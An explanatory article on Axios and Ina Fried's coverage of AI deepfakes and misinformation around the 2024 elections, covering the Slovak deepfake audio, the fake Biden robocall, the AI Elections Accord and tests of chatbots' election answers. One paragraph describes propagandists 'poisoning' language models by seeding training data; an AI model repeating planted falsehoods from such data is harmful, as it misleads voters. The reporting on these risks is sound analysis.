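# Ina Fried's coverage of AI deepfakes and misinformation in the 2024 elections

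## Fried, Axios AI+ and the warnings before 2024

Ina Fried is the chief technology correspondent of Axios, an American news site. She joined it in 2017, after a decade at CNET and periods at All Things Digital and Recode, and led its daily technology newsletter, Login, for six years. On 14 July 2023 Axios (2023) announced that Login would become Axios AI+ the following Monday, with a closer focus on artificial intelligence, and Fried named her colleague Ryan Heath as her partner. The two took turns presenting the newsletter. Heath opened the issues of 9 November 2023 and 7 May 2024, for example. Each issue took four or five minutes to read. It followed the Axios house format, Smart Brevity, which uses a few sentences and bullet points under stock labels, such as "Why it matters" for a story's significance and "Yes, but" for a complication. Other Axios reporters supplied many of the items,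 so the greeting "Ina here" identifies Fried as the presenter of an issue but not necessarily the writer of every story in it.

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought it to a mass public, two years before the 2024 American presidential election. A deepfake is audio, video or imagery made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive, and disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. *The Dual Nature of AI in Information Dissemination*, a scholarly article, uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods that people pass on unknowingly, but Fried used the word in the wider sense.

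### The article of July 2023

In the June 2023 Axios article *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election*, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted a campaign "full, full of false information that anyone can generate". Fried's *How AI will turbocharge misinformation*, published on 10 July 2023, a week before AI+ began, does not mention the 2024 election. Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei and co-founder Mike Allen connected it to the election that November, when they recommended it at the end of *What AI architects fear most (in 2024)*, their Axios column on fake content in the coming campaign.

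Fried began with the warnings of AI's "existential threats", which were then getting most of the attention. She wrote that many experts and researchers saw a near-certain rise in misinformation as a much more imminent risk. This claim is about timing, so it could be correct even if the misinformation turned out to do little harm.

Fried relied on Kate Starbird, a University of Washington professor who studies misinformation, to explain how AI systems produce falsehoods. Starbird first addressed accuracy, calling a language model "a BS generator". Such a model composes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, without checking the result against the facts, so its output sounds plausible whether or not it is true. Someone who asks a chatbot an honest question can therefore end up spreading a falsehood without anyone intending to deceive.

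Her second point was that generative AI makes it cheap to run a disinformation campaign, including one that sends a different message to each small audience. Her third was that propagandists can try to manipulate the models themselves. Developers train models on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, so a propagandist can publish material in the hope that a model will be trained on it and repeat it to users. Starbird called this "poisoning" the model.

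Fried then listed four responses, and she conceded a weakness in each.

- Provenance means recording where a piece of content came from and what happened to it afterwards. Fried cited the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative and a Microsoft plan to attach such data to everything its generative tools make. Text is the difficulty. People can easily remove a watermark from it, and the tools for recognising AI writing both missed AI text and flagged human text.
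- Regulation can collide with free speech protections. Fried still saw public value in making political advertisers identify their funders, and in banning harassment and extortion by deepfake.
- Detection by AI would be an open-ended arms race "at best", though she doubted that human moderators could keep up without it.
- Media literacy takes effort and money, and people who profit from a badly informed public may oppose it.

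These responses mostly address Starbird's second problem, the deliberate campaign. A provenance label on a photograph doesn't stop a chatbot from giving a voter the wrong polling date, and none of the four responses is aimed at poisoned training data. Google, Meta and Microsoft sent Fried statements. Meta said it applied the same rules to AI content as to any other content, including checks by outside fact-checkers. Fried reported no figures from the three companies on how much AI-made misinformation they were finding.

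### The 99% estimate

Fried wrote that, "by some estimates", AI content could soon account for 99% or more of all information on the internet. The figure likely comes from a magazine essay published in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. In *WHAT IF 99% OF THE METAVERSE IS MADE BY AI?*, Hvitved (2022) reported a remark by Timothy Shoup, her colleague at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies. Shoup would bet on AI generating 99% to 99.9% of the internet by 2025 to 2030 if GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, "gets loose". Hvitved gave no data or method for the number, and in the same paragraph she called forecasting a particular percentage "a futile exercise". If this is the source, the estimate Axios published was originally a bet about a hypothetical scenario.

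Other forecasts were slightly lower. VandeHei and Allen wrote in their column that AI could generate more than 90% of online content by 2025. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had put the figure at 90% by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Researchers have since measured the share for text, and it is far below any of these. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected statistically for the software's mistakes. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found 10% for English-language pages in July 2026. Pew reported the share that one detector flagged, without the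 same correction, which may explain part of the gap.

AI-written text makes up a higher share of newer material. Pew found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. FlowingData (2026) summarised research that classed roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The marketing agency Graphite puts the share at about half for new articles, blog posts and listicles, and it has stayed there for more than a year. Axios reported this levelling-off in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

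None of these counts covers images, audio or video, and Shoup's forecast runs to 2030. Still, 99% looks out of reach unless growth speeds up even more, by a great deal. The overall share that Visokay and colleagues measured has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, and at that pace it would be a little under 60% at the end of 2030.

The total is also a poor measure of what people read, or of whether it is true. In the same study, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked part of the web, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, compared with 11.6% on the few hundred most central domains. The total includes AI text that misleads no one, such as a roofing firm's home page written by a chatbot.

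### Whether AI text persuades better

Fried's article also included the claim that "some studies" had found AI-generated misinformation even more persuasive than the human kind. The closest match had come out twelve days earlier. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and 5G, some written by Twitter users and the rest by GPT-3. Participants judged whether each tweet was true or false. On average, they recognized 92% of the humans' false tweets as false, compared with 89% of GPT-3's.

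The researchers call that effect small. The gap was wider for accurate tweets, where people scored 0.84 on GPT-3's and 0.72 on those written by humans, so GPT-3 had a bigger advantage in conveying true information. The experiment tested whether people could recognise a falsehood, but not whether a tweet changed anybody's opinion, which is what persuasion usually means.

Two other projects did measure opinion. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, took six articles from covert Russian or Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. Washington Monthly (2023) discussed their findings on 6 June, before Fried wrote. Among 8,221 American respondents, 24.4% agreed with an article's main claim without reading any article, compared with 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version.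 Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles missed the intended argument, and when they were excluded, the difference between the originals and GPT-3's versions was no longer statistically significant. GPT-3 matched or beat the originals only when the researchers simulated human help by editing the prompts or picking the most persuasive of three drafts.

The other project was a set of three experiments from November and December 2022, with 4,829 participants. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) publicised the results while they were still a preprint. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version. Messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 moved support for policies such as an assault weapons ban by about 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale. Messages by ordinary people, included in two of the experiments, did about equally well. These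 texts were open advocacy for a policy, not misinformation.

So the evidence in July 2023 showed that AI text was about as persuasive as human text. The claim that it was "even more persuasive" depended on a three-point difference in a true-or-false quiz, or on a human editor choosing the best drafts. This doesn't weaken Starbird's argument about cost, because a propagandist gains a lot by getting equal quality for almost nothing. Goldstein and colleagues also expected newer models to do at least as well as GPT-3. But as with the 99% figure, Fried gave the "even more persuasive" claim one line and named no study, so readers could not tell how weak the support was.

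### The Slovak election

By the autumn of 2023, people who worried about 2024 had a real case to cite from Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September. Two days before the vote, a recording spread on social networks and by chain email. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with Monika Tódová, a journalist at the news outlet Denník N. The conversation never happened, but tens of thousands of people heard the recording, according to *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023). Šimečka and Tódová quickly denied it, but Slovakia forbids media discussion of election developments just before a vote, and the clip went viral during that period. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine.

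Axios' *Researchers, activists try to get ahead of AI-driven election misinformation*, from October 2023, reported that deepfakes had "moved from curiosity to serious problem" in Slovakia. It described a fake video of the defeated candidate buying votes, but the fabricated part was the audio. The International Press Institute's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse* describes a video carrying an audio clip.

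Other commentators went further and asked whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes". Much of the speculation arose because Šimečka had led in the exit polls and then lost. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) reply in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters, which probably made his support look smaller than it was. The gap between the polls and the result is also no evidence of the deepfake's influence, because people in exit polls report how they have just voted. A clip that changed votes two days earlier would have changed the exit polls too.

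De Nadal and Jančárik also point to conditions that long predate the recording. Pro-Kremlin websites and social media profiles had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed disinformation about election manipulation. They call the deepfake explanation "reductive", but they do not conclude that the clip was harmless, because prominent politicians shared it and it seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico channels on Telegram, a messaging app where its reach is hard to measure. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the fake played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters for Fico, but admits that the analysis is speculative because data are lacking. The clip was a serious attempt at deception just before a vote, and its effect on the result remains unknown.

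### The AI+ issue of 3 January 2024

Fried presented AI+'s first big election story of the new year, which Heath reported. "Welcome to the generative AI election era" (Axios, 2024) did not mention Slovakia. Heath wrote mainly about how few people and rules there were to prevent abuse. Established technology companies had cut their election integrity teams, and the newer AI companies had small, untested ones. He noted that Meta's integrity staff had peaked at more than 500 in 2019 but gave no current number, so the size of the cut is unclear.

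Heath wrote that the few guardrails in place were voluntary, including those that the White House had demanded. That fits poorly with the same story's report that states including California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington had already passed laws to ban political deepfakes or require their disclosure. YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram had begun to require labels on AI-made election advertisements or content. Arizona's election officials had spent two days in December practising how to spot and answer a deepfake video. Some of the responses on Fried's July list were therefore under way, though patchily.

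Heath cited Microsoft, which said it had caught Beijing running a network of accounts that used AI-generated material to sway American voters. He did not say how many voters had seen the material. He also warned that officials who use AI to clean up voter rolls or match signatures might disenfranchise legitimate voters.

The "Yes, but" paragraph, where a reader might expect doubts about these warnings, covered AI's usefulness to campaigns, for instance in drafting speeches. It did not address whether fakes would change votes. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Axios that Russia's interference in 2016 was "child's play" compared with what AI tools could do. Katie Harbath, a former head of election safety at Meta, gave the story's only caution against alarm, advising people to "panic responsibly" and not freak out about every single thing.

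## The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, eighteen days after Heath's story appeared in AI+, thousands of people in New Hampshire got a robocall in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The message, which Biden had not recorded, told them not to vote in the state's presidential primary that Tuesday.

The Democratic National Committee had decided that South Carolina would vote first in 2024, but New Hampshire law requires the state to hold the first primary, so the state defied the party and voted on 23 January. Biden did not campaign there or put his name on the ballot. His supporters asked voters to write it in, and the robocall threatened that effort.

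### How Steve Kramer produced the call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, ordered the call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, later reconstructed the scheme from subpoenaed emails, payment records and an interview with him. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote on Friday 19 January to Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, and asked it to place about 25,000 robocalls on Sunday night.

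At 8:57 on Saturday morning, Kramer emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician he knew who could use AI tools. Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024) identified Carpenter after he went public. Carpenter used ElevenLabs' software to clone Biden's voice, which means generating speech that sounds like him from recordings of him. He sent back two versions 76 minutes after Kramer's email, and Kramer's father paid him $150. Pindrop, a voice-security company, later traced the audio to ElevenLabs' software. Four days after the primary, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reported that ElevenLabs had banned the account used to make the audio.

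Kramer wrote the script himself and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. The message claimed that voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. It also told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", though voting in a primary has no effect on a person's right to vote in the general election.

Kramer then needed a phone number to use in falsifying the caller ID, a practice known as spoofing. He wanted a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he looked for one in the write-in campaign's federal filings. He chose the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party and the treasurer of Granite for America, a political committee behind the write-in effort.

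Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using the equipment of its sister company, Life Corporation, which passed them to carriers including Lingo Telecom. When a call enters the American phone network, the carrier attaches a rating of how sure it is that the caller may use the number shown. In its case against Lingo, the FCC alleged that the company gave 2,000 of the calls the highest rating. That rating made other carriers less likely to notice the spoofing. AI supplied the voice, but the call also depended on a false number and a careless carrier, neither of which involved AI.

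By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls. Kramer later told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 people.

### How it came to light

With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting had added a sentence telling people to call the displayed number if they wanted no more calls. Some recipients called it and reached Sullivan. She thought little of the first call, at about 6:17 p.m., but by eight o'clock she had received ten more from numbers she didn't know. Sullivan told Keith in *New Hampshire investigates a robocall that was made to sound like Biden* that she called one back from dinner, and a woman told her that Joe Biden had called.

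Sullivan complained to the state attorney general on Monday morning. *Fake Joe Biden robocall in New Hampshire tells Democrats not to vote* (Sherman, 2024) reported that the attorney general's office announced an investigation the same day, said the message seemed to be artificially generated and told voters to disregard it. The White House confirmed on Monday that the call was fake. Voters therefore had a public correction the day before the polls opened. In Slovakia, the rules on media coverage just before a vote had made such a correction harder.

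Gail Huntley, a 73-year-old Democrat, recognised Biden's voice at once but soon realised that the call was a scam because what he was saying made no sense. The fake voice was good enough over the phone that she did not suspect it, and she at first assumed that someone had taken Biden's words out of context. Swenson and Weissert (2024) reported her account in *‘What a bunch of malarkey’*, and also reported that Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, considered the recording a relatively low-quality fake.

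On 6 February the attorney general announced that investigators had traced the calls to companies in Texas. Carpenter told NBC News on 23 February that he had made the recording for Kramer, and Kramer admitted it two days later. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman who was challenging Biden, but he said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the call, which Phillips condemned.

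### What Axios reported

Axios covered the call on Monday 22 January in *Fake robocall in New Hampshire tells Dems not to vote in primary*, which drew on NBC News and on statements from the write-in campaign and the attorney general's office. The article said that nobody yet knew how many people had received the call, and warned that generative AI could amplify efforts to "suppress votes, libel candidates and incite violence", repeating wording from Heath's Axios story of 3 January. It credited Heath with a point about the difficulty of regulating speech. Axios later corrected the article to say that the write-in campaign, not Biden's own campaign, had condemned the call.

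Allen (2024) was more dramatic that afternoon in *The deepfake election*, an edition of another Axios newsletter. He recalled the experts' warnings that AI fakes could wreak havoc on the election and added, "It's already happening." Besides the robocall, he mentioned a chatbot imitating Phillips that OpenAI had just shut down. But Phillips's own supporters had built the chatbot, and the rule it broke banned political campaigning, so it was weak evidence of deception.

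In the same item, Heath said he expected "a wave of faked robocalls — and also video content" from then until Election Day.

Neither piece mentions Fried. Heath presented the 25 January issue of Axios AI+ and led with the pressure AI was putting on chief executives. Fried presented the 9 February issue, which came out the day after an FCC ruling on AI voices and led with her test of Meta's smart glasses. The coverage of the call should be credited to Axios, and the forecast to Heath.

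### Could the call have changed the result?

The number of calls limits how large the direct effect could have been. The election database of NHPR, New Hampshire's public radio network, lists 79,100 votes for Biden, 24,377 for the runner-up and 123,996 in all. Fox News' *2024 New Hampshire Primary Results* shows that the runner-up was Phillips.

If each of the 9,581 calls had kept home a different person who voted for Biden, he would still have had 69,519 votes, nearly three times as many as Phillips.

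Suppose the call kept everyone who received it from voting. If they would all have chosen Biden, the call cut his share from about 66% to 64%. If they would all have chosen Phillips, he would have had 33,958 votes without the call and still lost by more than 45,000. For Phillips to have lost the primary because of the robocall, each call would have had to keep almost six of his supporters at home.

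The real effect was probably far smaller than this ceiling. Some of the calls must have gone unanswered or to voicemail. Three recipients later sued Kramer, and all three had realised the caller wasn't Biden and had voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). They are not a fair sample, because someone who believed the call and stayed home may never have learned it was fake, and would be less likely to sue or speak to a reporter. The FCC did not have to establish how many people stayed home, because the law it applied requires an intent to defraud or cause harm, not success in doing so.

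Biden's lead was too large for the robocalls to have changed the winner. But the number of calls equalled nearly 8% of the votes cast, so a similar campaign might have changed the winner of a race decided by a few thousand votes.

The call also did harm that wouldn't show up in a vote count. Sullivan spent Sunday evening and all of Monday correcting the message, and the League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, diverted money and staff to the same job. The damage to trust is harder to measure. David Becker, a former Justice Department attorney who leads an election research centre, told Swenson and Weissert that the people behind such lies only need to convince the public that "you can't believe anything you're told", even if nobody believes the lies themselves. News coverage could have spread that effect to many people who never got the call.

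### The legal aftermath

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that the limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act cover voices generated by AI. A robocaller who uses a cloned voice therefore needs the recipient's prior consent, unless an exemption applies. The ruling's docket number shows that the FCC had opened the proceeding in 2023, though Kramer claimed that the regulations would never have changed without him. The ruling also did not clearly change the law for a call like his, because the fake Biden message was a recording and the words "or prerecorded" arguably covered it already.

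In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm. The fine was $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls the FCC verified, doubled because the misconduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful. A human impressionist's recording sent from the same spoofed number would also have broken this law, although the FCC cited the cloned voice in justifying the higher penalty. Lingo settled its own case in August 2024 for $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought (WBUR, 2024), and agreed to check its customers and their caller IDs more strictly.

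The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate against Kramer, based on the calls to 13 residents. A jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not approved. He also testified that he had meant the call as a warning about AI, and as his "one good deed this year".

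The evidence about his motive is mixed. Kramer told investigators that he chose Sullivan partly for her media contacts, which would make sense if he wanted the stunt to become news. But he gave that explanation in late February, after Carpenter had exposed him. On the Monday before the primary, he had texted Carpenter a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh". Carpenter says Kramer also told him that nobody could trace the call and asked him to delete their emails.

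Kramer lost the civil case. The League of Women Voters and the three voters sued him and the companies in March 2024 under the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state election laws. His acquittal did not block the suit because civil plaintiffs only have to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Lingo settled, and the League announced that Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation had accepted a judgment in which they acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

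Kramer never appeared in court. On 21 November 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire ruled against him by default on all four claims, awarded each voter $7,500 and barred him from running similar calls anywhere in the country. The League of Women Voters called this a "critical precedent", but its value as precedent is limited because a defendant who appeared in a future case could contest two points that Kramer did not. The court took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, and it had assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under the relevant section of the Voting Rights Act.

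In December 2025 Kramer said he would not pay the voters, and he was also refusing to pay the FCC's fine, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The FCC had been developing further rules on AI when Trump won the election, but by then it was showing signs of loosening regulation.

### Whether the wave came

The enforcement record does not show the wave of faked robocalls that Heath predicted. The FCC said the fine it proposed for Kramer in May 2024 was its first involving generative AI (Fortune, 2024). The law firm Perkins Coie counted the case as only the FCC's third against political robocalls of any kind since the previous presidential election. When the FCC set the penalty that September, it compared Kramer's scheme with earlier mass-spoofing cases and cited no other campaign that had cloned a politician's voice.

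Enforcement is slow and catches only the calls that somebody reports and traces. Kramer's calls were unusually easy to discover because they displayed the number of a well-connected Democrat, who then received the complaints. A smaller operation that displayed an unused number might have escaped notice. A whole wave of them is much less likely to have done so, because each would have had to reach thousands of voters without any of them alerting an official or a reporter. Heath's forecast also covered video, which can't be checked against phone records. The year's counts of deepfakes are better evidence for that part.

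Fear of punishment may have kept others from copying Kramer. Until Election Day, anyone tempted to do so could see that he faced a $6 million penalty and possibly decades in prison, and he was not acquitted until seven months after the vote. Cost does not explain the lack of imitators. Starbird had warned in Fried's July 2023 article that generative AI would make disinformation cheap, and Kramer's recording cost $150 and took a morning.

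## What the technology companies pledged, and what they did

On 15 January 2024, six days before Steve Kramer's robocall went out, OpenAI published its rules for the election year (OpenAI, 2024). It prohibited customers from using its models to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying, because it did not yet know how effective the models might be at personalised persuasion. It also prohibited chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates, and applications that discourage voting or misstate who can vote and when. Its image generator, DALL·E, would decline to make pictures of real people.

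OpenAI also promised to help people find accurate information. ChatGPT would direct Americans to CanIVote.org if they asked where to vote, under an arrangement with the National Association of Secretaries of State. OpenAI had also begun attaching provenance data to DALL·E 3 images, using a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

Axios' *OpenAI unveils plans for tackling abuse ahead of 2024 elections* warned that OpenAI could change these rules as its technology developed. The company had quietly deleted a ban on military uses from its policies the week before.

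Fried interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Davos on 17 January. Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in "uncomfortable" ways* (2024) reports that he admitted to being "nervous" about AI's effect on elections but wanted to avoid "fighting the last war". He did not say how many people would work on elections and rejected the idea that a large team would solve the problem. Axios added that Meta and TikTok had far more people on election security. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had no social network to police, but without a staffing figure outsiders could not tell how much effort it was making.

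OpenAI enforced the rules within about a week, against a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips. We Deserve Better, a political committee supporting him, had hired a start-up called Delphi to build the bot, which talked with people in real time. The bot carried a disclaimer that it was an AI tool, but NY1 (2024) reported that OpenAI had still suspended Delphi's account, and that Delphi said it had mistakenly believed the bot was acceptable.

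This was an easy case, though, because the bot had a public web address and its backers were publicly known. Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips* named the two entrepreneurs who founded the committee and the billionaire who gave it $1 million. Someone running a covert campaign would be much harder to find.

### The AI Elections Accord

On 13 February, Ashley Gold of Axios reported that six companies were about to make a joint pledge on deceptive election content. She had obtained a draft, and she credited Politico's European edition with reporting the pledge first (*Hill staffers chart path for AI legislation*, Axios policy newsletter, 2024). Gold thought the companies wanted to look responsible before anyone could accuse them of doing too little.

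Three days later, twenty companies announced the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference. That day's issue of Axios AI+, which Fried presented, did not mention the accord. It covered OpenAI's Sora, unveiled the day before, which could turn a written prompt into a realistic video up to a minute long. OpenAI told Axios that it would not release Sora widely any time soon, partly because it was still working on ways to reduce misinformation.

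The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) applies only to "convincing" audio, video and images made with AI. An item counts if it deceives people about how a candidate, election official or other important figure in an election looks, sounds or behaves, or if it misinforms voters about the time, place or method of voting. The accord covers large public platforms and openly released models, but not research models or those meant mainly for businesses.

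The signatories made eight commitments:

1. Develop technology to reduce the risks, such as watermarks, provenance data and detection software.
2. Assess their models to understand how people might abuse them.
3. Seek to detect deceptive AI election content on their platforms.
4. Seek to "appropriately address" the content they detect.
5. Share good practice with each other, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
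6. Tell the public how they deal with such content.
7. Keep consulting civil society groups and academics.
8. Support efforts to make the public more aware of the problem.

The list includes provenance, detection and media literacy, three of the four responses that Fried had discussed in July 2023. It does not include the fourth, regulation, although the companies acknowledged that protecting elections would require "government leadership".

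Much of the accord's wording makes its commitments hard to break. For instance, companies promised to be "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI content, "as appropriate", so a company could have labelled nothing by the end of 2024 and still claimed to have kept its promise. The accord does not ban deceptive content or require anyone to remove it. It sets no deadlines within the year, no penalties and no measures of progress, and it gives outsiders no right to check whether companies comply.

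The accord also commits platforms to consider context when they decide what to do about a deepfake, and to safeguard "educational, documentary, artistic, satirical, and political expression". Without this provision, a company might delete obvious parodies. But the accord does not define political expression, and the phrase could describe nearly any post about a candidate, so each platform keeps wide discretion.

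During Indonesia's election, the leader of a political party shared a video that cloned the face and voice of Suharto, the country's late dictator, and disclosed that it was made with AI. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, reported that some critics considered the video a misuse of AI to intimidate and sway voters. Because the post was political and open about its origin, the accord gave platforms little reason to act.

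The fake Biden call would have met the accord's definition, and ElevenLabs, whose software had cloned the voice, signed the accord. But the promises to detect and address fakes applied to online platforms, and no telephone carrier signed, so the accord addressed how someone like Kramer might make a recording but not how he delivered it.

The AI Elections Accord's press release, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), lists the original signatories, including companies that make generative AI, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Stability AI, and companies that distribute content, such as Meta, TikTok, Snap and X. Seven more signed later. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, was not among them.

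### The critics and the companies' reply

Some critics thought the companies had promised too little. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center told O'Brien and Swenson that the language was weaker than she might have expected, though she gave the companies credit for signing. Free Press, a media advocacy group, complained in an email titled *More empty promises in the face of alarming AI threats* that the accord was voluntary and banned nothing outright. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

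Others thought the accord dealt with the wrong problem. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, called it a positive step but wanted social networks to stop favouring the posts that get the most engagement in their recommendations. Researchers at New York University argued that the leading technological threat to the year's elections was the spread of false and hateful material on social media, rather than the use of AI to create it. Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, a report by the American public radio network NPR, quoted them and observed that the accord mostly described work already under way, such as Meta's plan to label AI images.

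Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, replied that each company "quite rightly" had its own content policies and that the accord was not meant as a straitjacket. He also argued that the companies had to cooperate because AI content moves quickly between platforms.

Clegg's first point explains why 20 very different companies did not agree on a single rule for removing content. His second is a good reason for some kind of agreement, since companies cannot read each other's provenance data without a common standard. But neither point explains why there was no outside audit. An auditor could have checked whether each company followed its own policies, even if those policies differed.

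### The gap that Alondra Nelson described

On 19 March 2024, Fried interviewed Alondra Nelson at an Axios conference in Washington. Nelson, who had led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for eight months under Biden, warned that chatbots gave voters wrong information even when nobody was trying to deceive anyone. This was also the first problem Kate Starbird had raised in Fried's 2023 article. Nelson said election officials who saw the test results "were mortified".

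Axios' *AI chatbots provide inaccurate election information, Former OSTP director warns* (2024) mistakenly reported that more than half of the chatbots had produced inaccurate information. About half of the answers were inaccurate, and all five models tested got some questions wrong.

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and Nelson's laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, ran the test. Nelson also co-wrote the report on it, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024). In January 2024 the group brought together more than 40 election officials and experts on AI and elections. They put 26 questions that a voter might ask to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral, which produced 130 answers. Teams of two to six people checked and voted on each answer.

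Majorities of raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful and 38% incomplete, according to Proof News. An answer counted as harmful if, for example, it could interfere with someone's access to their rights. GPT-4 did best by a wide margin, with five of its 26 answers (19%) rated inaccurate. Nearly half of Claude's answers were rated inaccurate, as were more than 60% of the answers from each of the other three models.

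Some of the errors could have kept people from voting. Nevada lets people register on the day of an election, but four of the five models gave a deadline weeks earlier. When asked where to vote in a mostly Black part of North Philadelphia, Gemini answered that no voting precinct had that postal code. Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message. All five models accurately answered one question, about evidence to share with people who believed the 2020 election was stolen. Proof News suggested that the companies might have installed safeguards for that subject, in which case they could have done the same for more ordinary questions.

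The percentages are not a reliable measure of what voters saw. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* acknowledges that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and that raters knew which model had written each answer. The testers also used the companies' interfaces for software developers, not their consumer chatbots. Meta called the results "meaningless" for this reason and said that its own chatbot mostly referred the same questions to official sources. Meta's objection is overstated, because some public chatbot services did use Llama 2, but it matters for judging OpenAI. Ten days before the test, OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT would refer users to CanIVote.org. None of GPT-4's answers mentioned the site, but the group did not test ChatGPT.

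The accord did not cover any of these errors. Its definition includes false information about when, where and how to vote, but only in audio, video or images, so it would have covered a deepfake that gave the wrong registration deadline but not a typed answer with the same mistake. The signatories were also concerned with intentional deception, and a chatbot's errors about Nevada's rules are not deliberate.

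Companies dealt with the problem separately, if at all. Google had said in December 2023 that it would limit which election questions its chatbot answered. In mid-February, after the test, Anthropic announced a trial in which a pop-up would direct Claude's American users to TurboVote, a non-partisan voting guide, but the pop-up did not appear in other companies' applications that used Claude. Research by the Center for Democracy & Technology also found that leading chatbots gave incorrect information in over a third of their answers to election questions, according to Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve*.

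### What the companies delivered

Three months after Munich, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action. The Brennan Center published the fullest assessment, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, in February 2025. By then, the 27 signatories had had three chances to report what they had done.

| Opportunity to report | Response |
|---|---|
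| Letter from Senator Mark Warner, May 2024 | 85% of companies gave some information |
| Progress updates on the accord's website, September 2024 | Fewer than half |
| Request from the Brennan Center, December 2024 | 12 of 27 |

Only six companies responded every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The reports that companies submitted covered about two-thirds of the commitments on average, and some were vague. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe what those teams did. Google was more specific, and its list included €25 million for media literacy.

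In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center accepted companies' claims without checking them, so these results mostly measure how well the companies reported their work. On public education, Google earned only a partial rating for its website update but full marks for its more detailed letter to Warner. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that submitted no report. Those companies may have done useful work without describing it, or they may have done nothing, but they did fall short on the commitment to inform the public.

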